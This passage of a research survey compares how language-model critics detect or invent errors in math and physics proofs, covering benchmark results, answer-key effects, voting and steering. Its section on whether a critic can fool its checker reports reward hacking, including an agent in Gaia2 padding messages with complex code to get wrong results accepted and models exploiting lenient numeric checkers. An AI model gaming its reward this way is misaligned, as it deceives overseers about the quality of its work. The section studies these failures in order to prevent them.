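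Independent evidence comes from the proofs the system accepted. Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a proof writer, which then revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians assessed the best proofs and found that they solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results show that passing many checks was a good sign of a correct proof, but they are weaker evidence of whether the verifier's objections to other proofs were real.

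The same reward scheme teaches the proof writer to report its own errors. The writer's reward weights the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of its self-assessment at 0.24. If the proof deserves a score of 0, the writer receives 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and nothing for calling the proof perfect. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

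In the last two rounds of training, the system also replaced human scoring of new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. The researchers report that these scores agreed well with expert judgements. Repeated analysis helps catch errors the verifier finds only occasionally, but if the verifier always misses a type of error, proofs with only that type of error would score 1, and the next verifier would be trained to miss it too.

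*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to models that check images. It compares having a meta-verifier examine a written explanation of the fault with having it examine a box drawn around the fault.

### Comparing critiques with expert annotations

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave the checker an easier task than that of Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier, which had to work out for itself whether a reported error existed. Experts with doctoral-level training had already annotated the proofs, which were for university-level problems, and the checker, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared each critique with their notes. It gave the critique one of four scores, based on whether the verdict was right, whether the critique covered the errors the experts had found and whether the reasons were sound. This score was the reward. The checker's assessments agreed with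 those of human experts 96.7 per cent of the time.

The experts marked the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole proof, and listed separately the errors that a small correction or extra justification would fix. They looked past the first error because model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip before the fatal one. A reward based on these notes can distinguish a critic that finds the fatal error from one that rejects the proof over a slip in notation.

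The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that the critic rejected as the researchers added each part of the method in turn. A rejection counts whether or not the critic located the error.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
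| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward that also depends on the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepted only if all eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the critic's reasons helped it reject invalid proofs without accepting fewer valid ones. However, the gain of 4.8 percentage points came from fewer than five proofs, and the test scored only verdicts, so it does not show how much the reasons improved. The balance of valid and invalid proofs in the training data had a larger effect. The additional annotated proofs were difficult and mostly invalid, and training on them made the critic reject over two fifths of valid proofs. The researchers then had models repair faulty proofs using the experts'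 suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. With these examples, the critic's acceptance rate for valid proofs rose by almost 25 percentage points. The repaired proofs had passed checks by other models, but some may still contain errors.

A reward for verdicts alone can credit a critic that rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 888 proofs from the wider benchmark. When they counted a rejection only if its reasons matched the experts' notes, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points.

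### Whether a critic can fool its checker

A meta-verifier reduces the reward for invented errors only if it recognizes them. If it accepts some of them, training will favour whichever kind it accepts. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. Mistaken acceptances matter most here, and model judges often make them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70 per cent of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong solutions.

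A more accurate checker is harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a second model to check the answers against lists of criteria and a panel of other models to provide reference judgements. When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the panel's assessment improved much less and then levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b, which agreed 92 per cent of the time, the two rose together. The panel still rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the points that this checker newly credited during training, although that share did not grow. Kong and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b as their checker, and gave it expert notes to help.

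High average agreement is not enough, because a model can learn to produce the cases that the checker gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows this with a checker that also accepted numerical answers close to the correct one. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct value halved the range of wrong answers that passed but made training results worse, apparently because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Similarly, a critic could exploit a meta-verifier that agreed with experts on 97 per cent of critiques if the other 3 per cent had something in common, such as a vague complaint about missing justification.

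In the same experiments, the effect of a loophole depended mainly on how often the model showed the triggering behaviour before training and on how well that behaviour matched the true goal. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes using such differences between loopholes to screen model judges before training. Some exploits are strange enough to notice by reading the outputs. During experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

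A judge that is hard to persuade can weaken a critic's training, because the critic gets no reward for reporting a real error if the judge ignores it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared two ways of training a critic on solutions known to be correct or incorrect. A critic rewarded for its own verdict learned to classify solutions, but one rewarded for leading a model judge to the correct verdict improved slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

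The most direct test is for people to examine the trained model's outputs that the checker accepts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did this for a model that looks for counterexamples to mathematical statements. Another model had written a checking program for each theorem. One of the researchers independently judged 177 outputs, 101 of which the programs had accepted, and found no mistake caused by a faulty program and no sign of reward hacking. A sample of this size can rule out only fairly common exploits. If 3 per cent of accepted outputs had relied on an exploit, a random sample of 101 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

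## How often critics miss errors and how often they invent them

Critics miss errors in faulty solutions and report errors in correct ones. The relative frequency of these two mistakes varies with the model, the difficulty of the problem, the author of the solution and the information the critic receives.

### Results on *ProcessBench*

The most extreme examples are general-purpose language models from 2024, which Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as critics on *ProcessBench*. The table shows results for seven of them on the OlympiadBench part, which contains 661 faulty and 339 clean solutions.

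| Critic | Error accuracy | Clean accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.1% | 99.1% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.5% | 33.9% | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 |
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B reported errors in all but five of the error-free solutions. Its error accuracy was slightly higher than that of Llama-3.3-70B, a far better critic, because a model that flags nearly every solution has many chances to pick the right step by luck. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reported no errors in all but three of the error-free solutions, but it located only 14 first errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, avoided both problems.

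The figures for the open models come from a majority vote over eight responses, and a single response can give very different results. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered once, always choosing the most probable next token, it accepted only 13.3 per cent of the error-free solutions and located no first errors. A critic that objected to most solutions would have located some first errors by chance, so many of these responses probably contained no usable verdict.

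On harder problems, GPT-4o located fewer errors and invented more, while Llama-3.3-70B mostly just located fewer. Between the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, GPT-4o's error accuracy fell from 70.0 to 45.2 per cent and its clean accuracy from 91.2 to 65.6 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B's error accuracy fell further, from 72.5 to 28.2 per cent, but it still passed 90.5 per cent of the clean solutions on Omni-MATH.

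Small open models have since improved. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, with the standard *ProcessBench* prompt and without extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B had an average balanced F1 of 65.9, about twice the 32.6 that Zheng and colleagues recorded for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the older model used a majority vote. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B located 54.0 per cent of first errors and passed 76.1 per cent of error-free solutions. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B located 7.7 per cent and passed 78.8 per cent.

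Qwen3-8B both misses errors and invents them, even on simple problems. One solution simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, and the critic repeated the calculation and approved it. Another solution correctly described a rectangle as 4 yards by 5 yards, but the critic rejected the step over which side was the length and which the width, although the area is 20 square yards either way. Zhou and colleagues think that the critic's written reasoning in such cases mainly justifies a verdict it has already reached, and they cite evidence from the model's internal states.

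### Stronger authors and harder proofs

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on *Hard2Verify*, whose solutions come from newer and stronger models than those in *ProcessBench*. The table shows results from the task in which verifiers were asked directly for the first wrong step.

| Verifier | Error accuracy | Clean accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 78.6% | 69.7 |
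| gpt-oss-120B | 49.4% | 78.6% | 60.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.8% | 92.9% | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.0% | 81.0% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.1% | 55.6% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 92.9% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3% | 97.6% | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B, which had an average balanced F1 of 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, found two of the 158 first errors here. The weaker critics' leniency is clearest when they label every step. GPT-4.1 accepted 98 per cent of the correct steps but also 86 per cent of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted 94 per cent of the correct steps and 21 per cent of the wrong ones. Across the critics, weaker performance came mainly from accepting more wrong steps.

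Clean accuracy is uncertain on this test because only 42 of the 200 solutions are clean. GPT-5 passed 33 of them, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 88 per cent.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from a balanced F1 of 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Unlike the weak critics, it failed in both directions, flagging almost half of the clean solutions and missing or misplacing most first errors. The size of the fall is uncertain because the published percentages are possible only if Pandit and colleagues scored this model on just 82 of the 158 faulty solutions. The cause is also hard to isolate because *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and stricter rules about justification than *ProcessBench*.

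Some of the missed errors were in solutions that proved only part of what they claimed. Pandit and colleagues examined the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical but had shown only that they were equal at a single point. That is not enough, because *x*² and *x* are equal at *x* = 1 but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalization from a single point.

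In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number as a whole number *m* plus a fraction *β* and argued by cases. It covered an odd *m* and a *β* of at least 2/3, but missed the case where *m* is even and *β* is below 1/3. It also invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread between whole numbers, without saying how it applied. Seed-OSS-36B approved this step too. Such omissions are probably harder to notice than false statements, because the critic has to work out what the proof should have contained.

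The test was still hard for small models in 2026. Even in its reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B located only 12.8 per cent of first errors with the basic prompt of Zhou and colleagues, though it passed 94.0 per cent of error-free solutions. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did better when Barkallah and colleagues had it read each proof eight times and counted a step as flagged if any reading flagged it. This caught about 90 per cent of the wrong steps but also produced more false flags.

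### Solving skill and the author of the solution

Pandit and colleagues found that critics' ranking on *Hard2Verify* roughly matched their ability to solve difficult problems, and suggested that checking may require some level of solving skill. Kong and colleagues found a weaker link between the two skills in newer models. They tested eleven models as critics of university-level proofs and measured how many undergraduate proof problems each could solve. The table gives six of the results.

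| Model | Undergraduate problems solved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
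| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

A critic's skill at solving problems does not determine how strict it will be. Claude Opus 4.8 solved almost three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but rejected a slightly smaller share of the invalid proofs. Kimi K2.6 solved fewer problems than Opus but rejected many more invalid proofs, as well as more valid ones. Kong and colleagues found that better solvers were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs, but some also rejected valid proofs over minor issues.

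These rates probably overstate how many errors the models would miss in an ordinary sample of proofs. The researchers selected proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge. This helps the test separate strong critics from weak ones, but it also removes the obvious errors that most critics would catch.

Pandit and colleagues examined whether models check proofs better than they write them. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions, then compared, for each problem, the share of steps the model had written correctly with the share it labelled correctly. The second share was usually higher, and they took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the two shares would be equal for a critic that approved every step. If 60 per cent of a solution's steps are correct, approving all of them gives 60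 per cent accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that the models usually did better than approving every step, which is a low standard.

How easily critics find errors also depends on which model wrote the solution. All three critics caught wrong steps most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble catching Gemini's. Weaker authors may make mistakes that are easier to spot. The scoring may also add to the difference. It counts every step that inherits a mistake as wrong, so finding one early mistake can help a critic reject many later steps.

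Gemini was also more likely to accept correct steps in its own solutions (92.9 per cent) than in GPT-5's (85.1 per cent). This may be because it favours its own style, or because models are better at following arguments they would have made themselves.

Yeadon and colleagues found that critics in physics showed no consistent preference for their own model family's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a set of solutions that included its own, and Claude Fable 5 judged some by Claude Opus 4.7. Each detected errors from its own family slightly more often in one condition and slightly less often in another. The samples were too small to reveal a difference much below 20 percentage points.

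### Eight critics on physics solutions

The physics study directly compares older open models with strong models of 2026. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight critics the 237 solutions described earlier, which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for 79 questions. Of these, 130 were clean, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the correct answer despite an error. The table shows how well the critics detected that a solution contained an error, regardless of where they located it, when they could not see the correct answer.

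| Critic | All solutions flagged | Faulty solutions flagged | Clean solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5% | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
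| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged the most faulty solutions, but it also flagged about 120 of the 130 clean ones. About 46 per cent of the solutions it flagged were faulty, compared with 45 per cent of all solutions, so a flag from it was almost no evidence of an error. Claude Fable 5 flagged 77 faulty solutions and only five clean ones. Kimi K3 was run with little reasoning to save money, so its result does not represent what the model can do.

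The critics also rated their confidence, from 0 to 100, that each solution contained an error. These ratings help distinguish a critic that is too strict from one that cannot tell good work from bad. If a strict critic were more confident about real errors than about invented ones, a user could ignore its less confident objections. The measure is the chance that a critic gives a random faulty solution a higher rating than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5 reached 90.1 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 47.3 per cent, so ignoring its less confident objections would not have made it a useful critic.

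Locating errors was harder than detecting them. On average, the critics flagged 61.9 per cent of the faulty solutions but named the exact first error in 26.1 per cent. Doubtful labels account for part of this gap. On 19 solutions where the step chosen by the physicists matched both the labelling models' choice and the final label, the critics named that step 38.2 per cent of the time. Obvious errors are also more likely to produce such agreement, so 38.2 per cent is not a corrected estimate for the whole set.

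### How a supplied answer changes the verdict

A test of critics usually comes with an answer key, and researchers often show it to the critic. Yeadon and colleagues studied the effect by giving the same critics different information about the answer. In one condition, they showed critics the correct answer but warned that it was unverified. In another, they told critics that the answer was known to be correct and reminded them that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

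Average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7 per cent without the answer to 71.2 per cent with the unverified answer and 79.6 per cent with the certified one. With an answer, the critics flagged more faulty solutions and fewer clean ones. But a program that flagged every solution with a wrong final answer would have reached 88.8 per cent without checking any of the physics. It would have caught all 83 solutions with wrong answers and passed all the clean ones, but missed all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

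On solutions with wrong answers, giving critics the certified answer raised the detection rate by an average of 29.9 percentage points, and every critic then flagged between 85.5 and 98.8 per cent of these solutions. Qwen3-32B was far behind Claude Fable 5 without the answer but came within three points of it with the answer. On flawed solutions with correct answers, the detection rate changed by −8.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). There is therefore no evidence that the answer helped on these solutions, but the sample is too small to establish that it did harm.

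In a further experiment, critics judged a solution without the answer and could revise their verdict after seeing it. Of the solutions they had first passed, they then flagged 93.8 per cent of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0 per cent of the flawed ones that reached the correct answer. Seeing the answer also led critics to withdraw objections more often than critics who were only invited to reconsider. The withdrawal rate was 41 percentage points higher on solutions without errors, where withdrawing was right, and 19 points higher on flawed solutions with correct answers, where the objection had been justified.

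These comparisons involve different solutions, so the solutions with wrong answers might contain errors that are easier to find. To test the effect of the answer itself, the researchers tested seven critics, keeping each solution unchanged but replacing the certified answer with a false one.

1. **A false answer that matched the solution.** For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the critics learned that the solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer.
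2. **A false answer that conflicted with the solution.** For 50 clean solutions, the critics received a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share they flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the critic blamed a step inside the reasoning and not the conclusion.

The matching false answer also made critics miss errors they had found without it. In 177 cases, a critic given no answer had named the exact first error. Critics passed 98 of these solutions when given the matching false answer, but only two when given the true answer. The conflicting answer led critics to find fault with steps labeled correct.

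Stronger critics also missed more errors when given a matching false answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3 per cent of these faulty solutions without an answer and 19.2 per cent with the false one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84.1 to 26.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed least because it continued to flag most solutions whatever answer it received.

A critic can reasonably require more evidence before objecting to a solution when its answer is known to be correct. In this set, 16 per cent of solutions with correct answers were faulty, compared with 45 per cent of all solutions. But the critic's score then combines two skills, checking the argument and comparing the conclusion with a key. Reference answers can also be wrong without anyone tampering with them, as the researchers found when they reviewed the physics questions. When a model reproduces such an answer, its critic is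 in the same position as in the first experiment.

The experiments with false answers provide much stronger evidence than the result on the 24 flawed correct-answer solutions, because that group is small and its labels depend heavily on the lead author's judgement. Two of the errors in that group undermined the argument for the answer. Critics detected these especially often when they had not seen the answer, 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent when they had, but two solutions are too few to support a general conclusion. A weakness of the second false-answer experiment is that it treats every solution labelled clean as free of errors. Claude Fable 5 gave usable verdicts in both relevant conditions for only 38 of the 50 clean solutions, and the researchers had consulted it on about three disputed labels, but leaving the model out barely changed the averages. All the errors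 were ordinary mistakes, so the study does not measure how critics would cope with an author trying to deceive them.

### What makes critics more or less ready to object

A reference answer that matches the solution's makes critics more likely to approve faulty work, and one that conflicts makes them more likely to reject sound work. In these tests, critics were also more likely to approve faulty work from a stronger author. The wording of the request matters too. Pandit and colleagues asked critics either to name the first wrong step in a *Hard2Verify* solution or to label every step, and in the second case they took the earliest step labelled wrong as the predicted first error. The table shows five critics under both requests, with some of the accuracies calculated from the published averages.

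| Critic | Clean accuracy, asked for the first error | Clean accuracy, labelling every step | Error accuracy, asked for the first error | Error accuracy, labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 81.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% | 90.5% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 97.6% | 30.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.9% | 90.5% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

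Asking critics to label every step, instead of finding only the first wrong one, raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a critic inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the critic can judge them well. Of the 23 critics in the study, 19 correctly accepted more error-free solutions when they labelled every step. Gemini's gain came entirely from inventing fewer errors, as its accuracy at finding real errors fell slightly. Asking for the first wrong step may suggest to a critic that there is one, even when the instructions allow it to answer that there is none.

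More time to reason also helped on *Hard2Verify*. When gpt-oss-120B labelled every step, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. GPT-5 gained about 12 per cent over its score at the lowest setting.

Showing a critic only part of the solution made it less reliable. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues also revealed the solutions one step at a time, as a system monitoring another model's work in progress would receive them. The share of faulty solutions that critics missed rose from 38.3 per cent with the whole text to 42.2 per cent, and exact localization fell from 26.1 to 19.6 per cent. Errors may have been harder to notice without a visible conclusion. Judging every step separately also gave the critics more chances to raise a false alarm. Claude Fable 5 still passed 96.7 per cent of clean solutions in this condition, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash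 passed only 17.8 per cent.

The same model can be lenient on one test and strict on another. Llama-3.3-70B passed 97.6 per cent of error-free solutions on *Hard2Verify* but only 54.3 per cent in the physics study. A stricter definition of error cannot explain the additional false alarms, because the physics rules were more forgiving and did not count a missing justification as an error. The tests also differed in subject, prompt and output format, and nobody has separated these effects. A critic's false-alarm rate in competition mathematics may therefore not hold in another subject, or even with another prompt.

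## Changing a critic's strictness without retraining it

Users can make a critic stricter or more lenient by rewording its prompt, having it read a solution several times, or altering its internal state as it writes. With many of these changes, the critic catches more errors but also rejects more clean solutions, or the reverse. A change improves the critic if it raises error accuracy or clean accuracy without lowering the other.

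Balanced F1 can rise whether a stricter prompt improves both accuracies or raises one and lowers the other. Zhou and colleagues compared the standard *ProcessBench* prompt with one that told the critic to be more critical. Averaged over the four collections, the stricter prompt raised Qwen3-8B's error accuracy from 55.2 to 60.6 per cent and its clean accuracy from 82.2 to 83.2 per cent. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, error accuracy rose from 12.0 to 16.0 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 85.5 to 60.5 per cent. Its balanced F1 still rose from 20.9 to 25.1 because the score depends mostly on the lower of the two accuracies. If half the solutions were faulty, Qwen3-1.7B would locate about 0.8 first errors for every clean solution it wrongly flagged under the standard prompt, but only 0.4 under the stricter one.

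### Reading the same solution several times

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a critic can reach different verdicts on the same solution. A majority vote over several readings adopts the most common verdict. The pessimistic rule rejects a solution if even one of *k* readings reports an error. Suppose a critic objects to a faulty solution in 30 per cent of independent readings and to a clean one in 5 per cent. With two readings, the pessimistic rule rejects the faulty solution 51 per cent of the time and the clean one about 10 per cent of the time.

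| Rule | Chance of flagging the faulty solution | Chance of flagging the clean solution |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of nine readings | 10% | Below 0.01% |
| Any of nine readings | 96% | 37% |

Majority voting reinforces the critic's usual verdict, so it removes occasional false alarms but also discards real errors that the critic detects only now and then. Under the pessimistic rule, another reading can add an objection but never remove one, so increasing *k* never lowers the number of faulty solutions rejected or the number of clean ones, whether or not the readings are independent. Exact localization can still get worse, because an added flag may fall on a correct step before the real error.

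On *ProcessBench*, QwQ-32B-Preview was much more accurate with majority voting than with greedy decoding. Zheng and colleagues compared greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, with a vote over eight sampled responses. On the MATH collection, voting raised error accuracy from 58.6 to 78.1 per cent and clean accuracy from 54.2 to 79.3 per cent. On Omni-MATH, error accuracy rose from 29.5 to 55.7 per cent and clean accuracy from 41.9 to 68.0 per cent. Some of this gain may come from sampling rather than voting, since the comparison did not include a single sampled response. Greedy decoding would have lowered both accuracies if it sometimes left the model without a usable verdict.

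Voting helped other models less, or only changed how strict they were. On Omni-MATH, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's error accuracy by about one percentage point and its clean accuracy by four. Qwen2.5-7B became stricter on MATH, where its error accuracy rose from 23.7 to 30.8 per cent while its clean accuracy fell from 63.8 to 45.1.

### More readings or longer reasoning

Pandit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from voting on *Hard2Verify*. They collected 32 responses per solution from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, then simulated majority votes on each step using 4 to 16 of them. Balanced F1 stayed close to its single-response level of 59.7, while one response at the highest reasoning setting reached 70.9. Pandit and colleagues suggest that because checking is a sequential task, thinking longer about each step helps more than combining several quick judgements.

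That explanation fits gpt-oss-20B, but QwQ-32B-Preview's gain suggests that voting can help even when each reading already includes long reasoning. The difficulty of the errors probably matters too. Voting produces the right verdict only if the critic reaches it more often than any single wrong one, and on *Hard2Verify* many critics usually overlook the error. The two experiments also used different models and scores, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

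In *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), voting over far more readings did not improve accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B judged 200 solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake up to 241 times each, with extended reasoning switched off. Exact accuracy was 51.6 per cent for one reading and 51.0 per cent for a vote over all 241. The model gave the same label every time on 90 of the solutions. On another 44, the correct label appeared but was not the most common.

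Voting can improve a critic even when it finds few additional errors. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on *Hard2Verify*. A vote over eight readings raised its clean accuracy from 78.6 to 92.1 per cent, while its error accuracy barely changed, from 18.0 to 18.8 per cent. Balanced F1 rose by only about two points, although the critic's flags had become much more trustworthy.

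### What the pessimistic rule costs

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of Olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts. Critics had to accept or reject whole proofs, and only proofs with full marks counted as correct. Majority voting changed almost nothing, while the pessimistic rule steadily improved balanced F1 as the number of readings grew.

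Reading every proof twelve times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers designed a progressive version. The critic first reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, with the full text always available for context. Checking stops after the first round that finds an error, so obvious mistakes take little compute to catch. For GPT-5-mini, balanced F1 was 78 with one reading, 87 with twelve and 85 with the progressive version, which used about a fifth as much compute as twelve readings.

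The progressive version still made GPT-5-mini stricter. Across all 1,000 proofs, the share of faulty proofs it rejected rose from about 66 to 82 per cent, and the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91.7 to 85.0 per cent. If half the proofs were faulty, these rates would mean about eight faulty proofs rejected for every correct one before the change, and between five and six afterwards. That may suit someone who must not let a faulty proof through, but each rejection is weaker evidence of an error.

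Some of the lost accuracy on correct proofs may be due to wrong labels. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs with full marks that GPT-5 had rejected under the progressive version. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed in nine of them and a minor flaw in another nine. They considered the other two objections nonsense, compared with 18 of 20 for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The extra rejections thus seem to be based mostly on real flaws when the critic is strong and mostly on invented ones when it is weak. However, Huang and colleagues designed the method and made these judgements themselves, so an independent review would be stronger evidence.

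### Steering the critic's internal state

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Critics on *ProcessBench* often write one paragraph about each step of the solution, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the hidden state at the blank line already encodes whether the critic is likely to accept or reject the next step.

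1. They had the critic check each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions that it had passed as clean at least once and whose first error it had located at least once.
2. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the critic's paragraph on the wrong step.
3. They averaged these states separately for wrongful acceptances and correct rejections. The difference between the two averages is a direction that points towards strictness.

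A second direction, found in the same way from 500 clean solutions, points from wrongful rejection towards correct acceptance. Steering the critic means adding a multiple of one direction to the hidden state at every blank line and then rescaling the result to the hidden state's original length. With *h* as the hidden state, *d* as the direction and *α* as the strength, the new state is ‖*h*‖(*h* + *αd*)/‖*h* + *αd*‖.

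This worked on Qwen3-8B without changing the model's weights. On the MATH collection, the strict direction made the critic accept up to 33.3 per cent fewer faulty solutions, and the lenient direction made it reject up to 56.5 per cent fewer error-free ones. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36.

Steering also changed the critic's written reasons. With the strict direction, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that −16 + 100 is 84, instead of repeating the wrong sum described earlier, and rejected the step. With the lenient direction, it dropped its objection to how the solution named the rectangle's sides and confirmed the area. Both changes fit the researchers' view that the written reasons partly follow the verdict.

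Uniform steering applies the same push to every solution, so it only exchanges missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse. A critic pushed towards rejection also becomes more likely to reject correct steps. On *ProcessBench*, uniform strict steering gave Qwen3-8B about the same error accuracy as the researchers' more selective method, but much lower clean accuracy.

The selective method, VerifySteer, first estimates whether the solution is correct. It does this with a correctness probe, a small trained network that takes as input the critic's hidden states for the problem and solution before the critic starts writing. VerifySteer applies the strict direction if the solution is probably wrong, the lenient direction if it is probably right, and neither if the estimate is uncertain. It also skips any blank line where the hidden state already points far enough in the chosen direction, because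 unnecessary steering can make the critic flag the wrong step.

The table shows error accuracy followed by clean accuracy, in per cent. With the Qwen3 models, all three methods use the stricter prompts. The votes use four readings on *ProcessBench* and eight on *Hard2Verify*. The *ProcessBench* figures are averages over the four collections. FARE-20B is a critic that its developers trained from gpt-oss-20B, and all three methods use the prompt from that training.

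| Critic and test | One reading | Majority vote | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, *ProcessBench* | 16.0 / 60.5 | 16.2 / 67.8 | 19.1 / 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, *ProcessBench* | 60.6 / 83.2 | 64.3 / 82.8 | 63.7 / 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, *Hard2Verify* | 18.0 / 78.6 | 18.8 / 92.1 | 21.5 / 76.2 |
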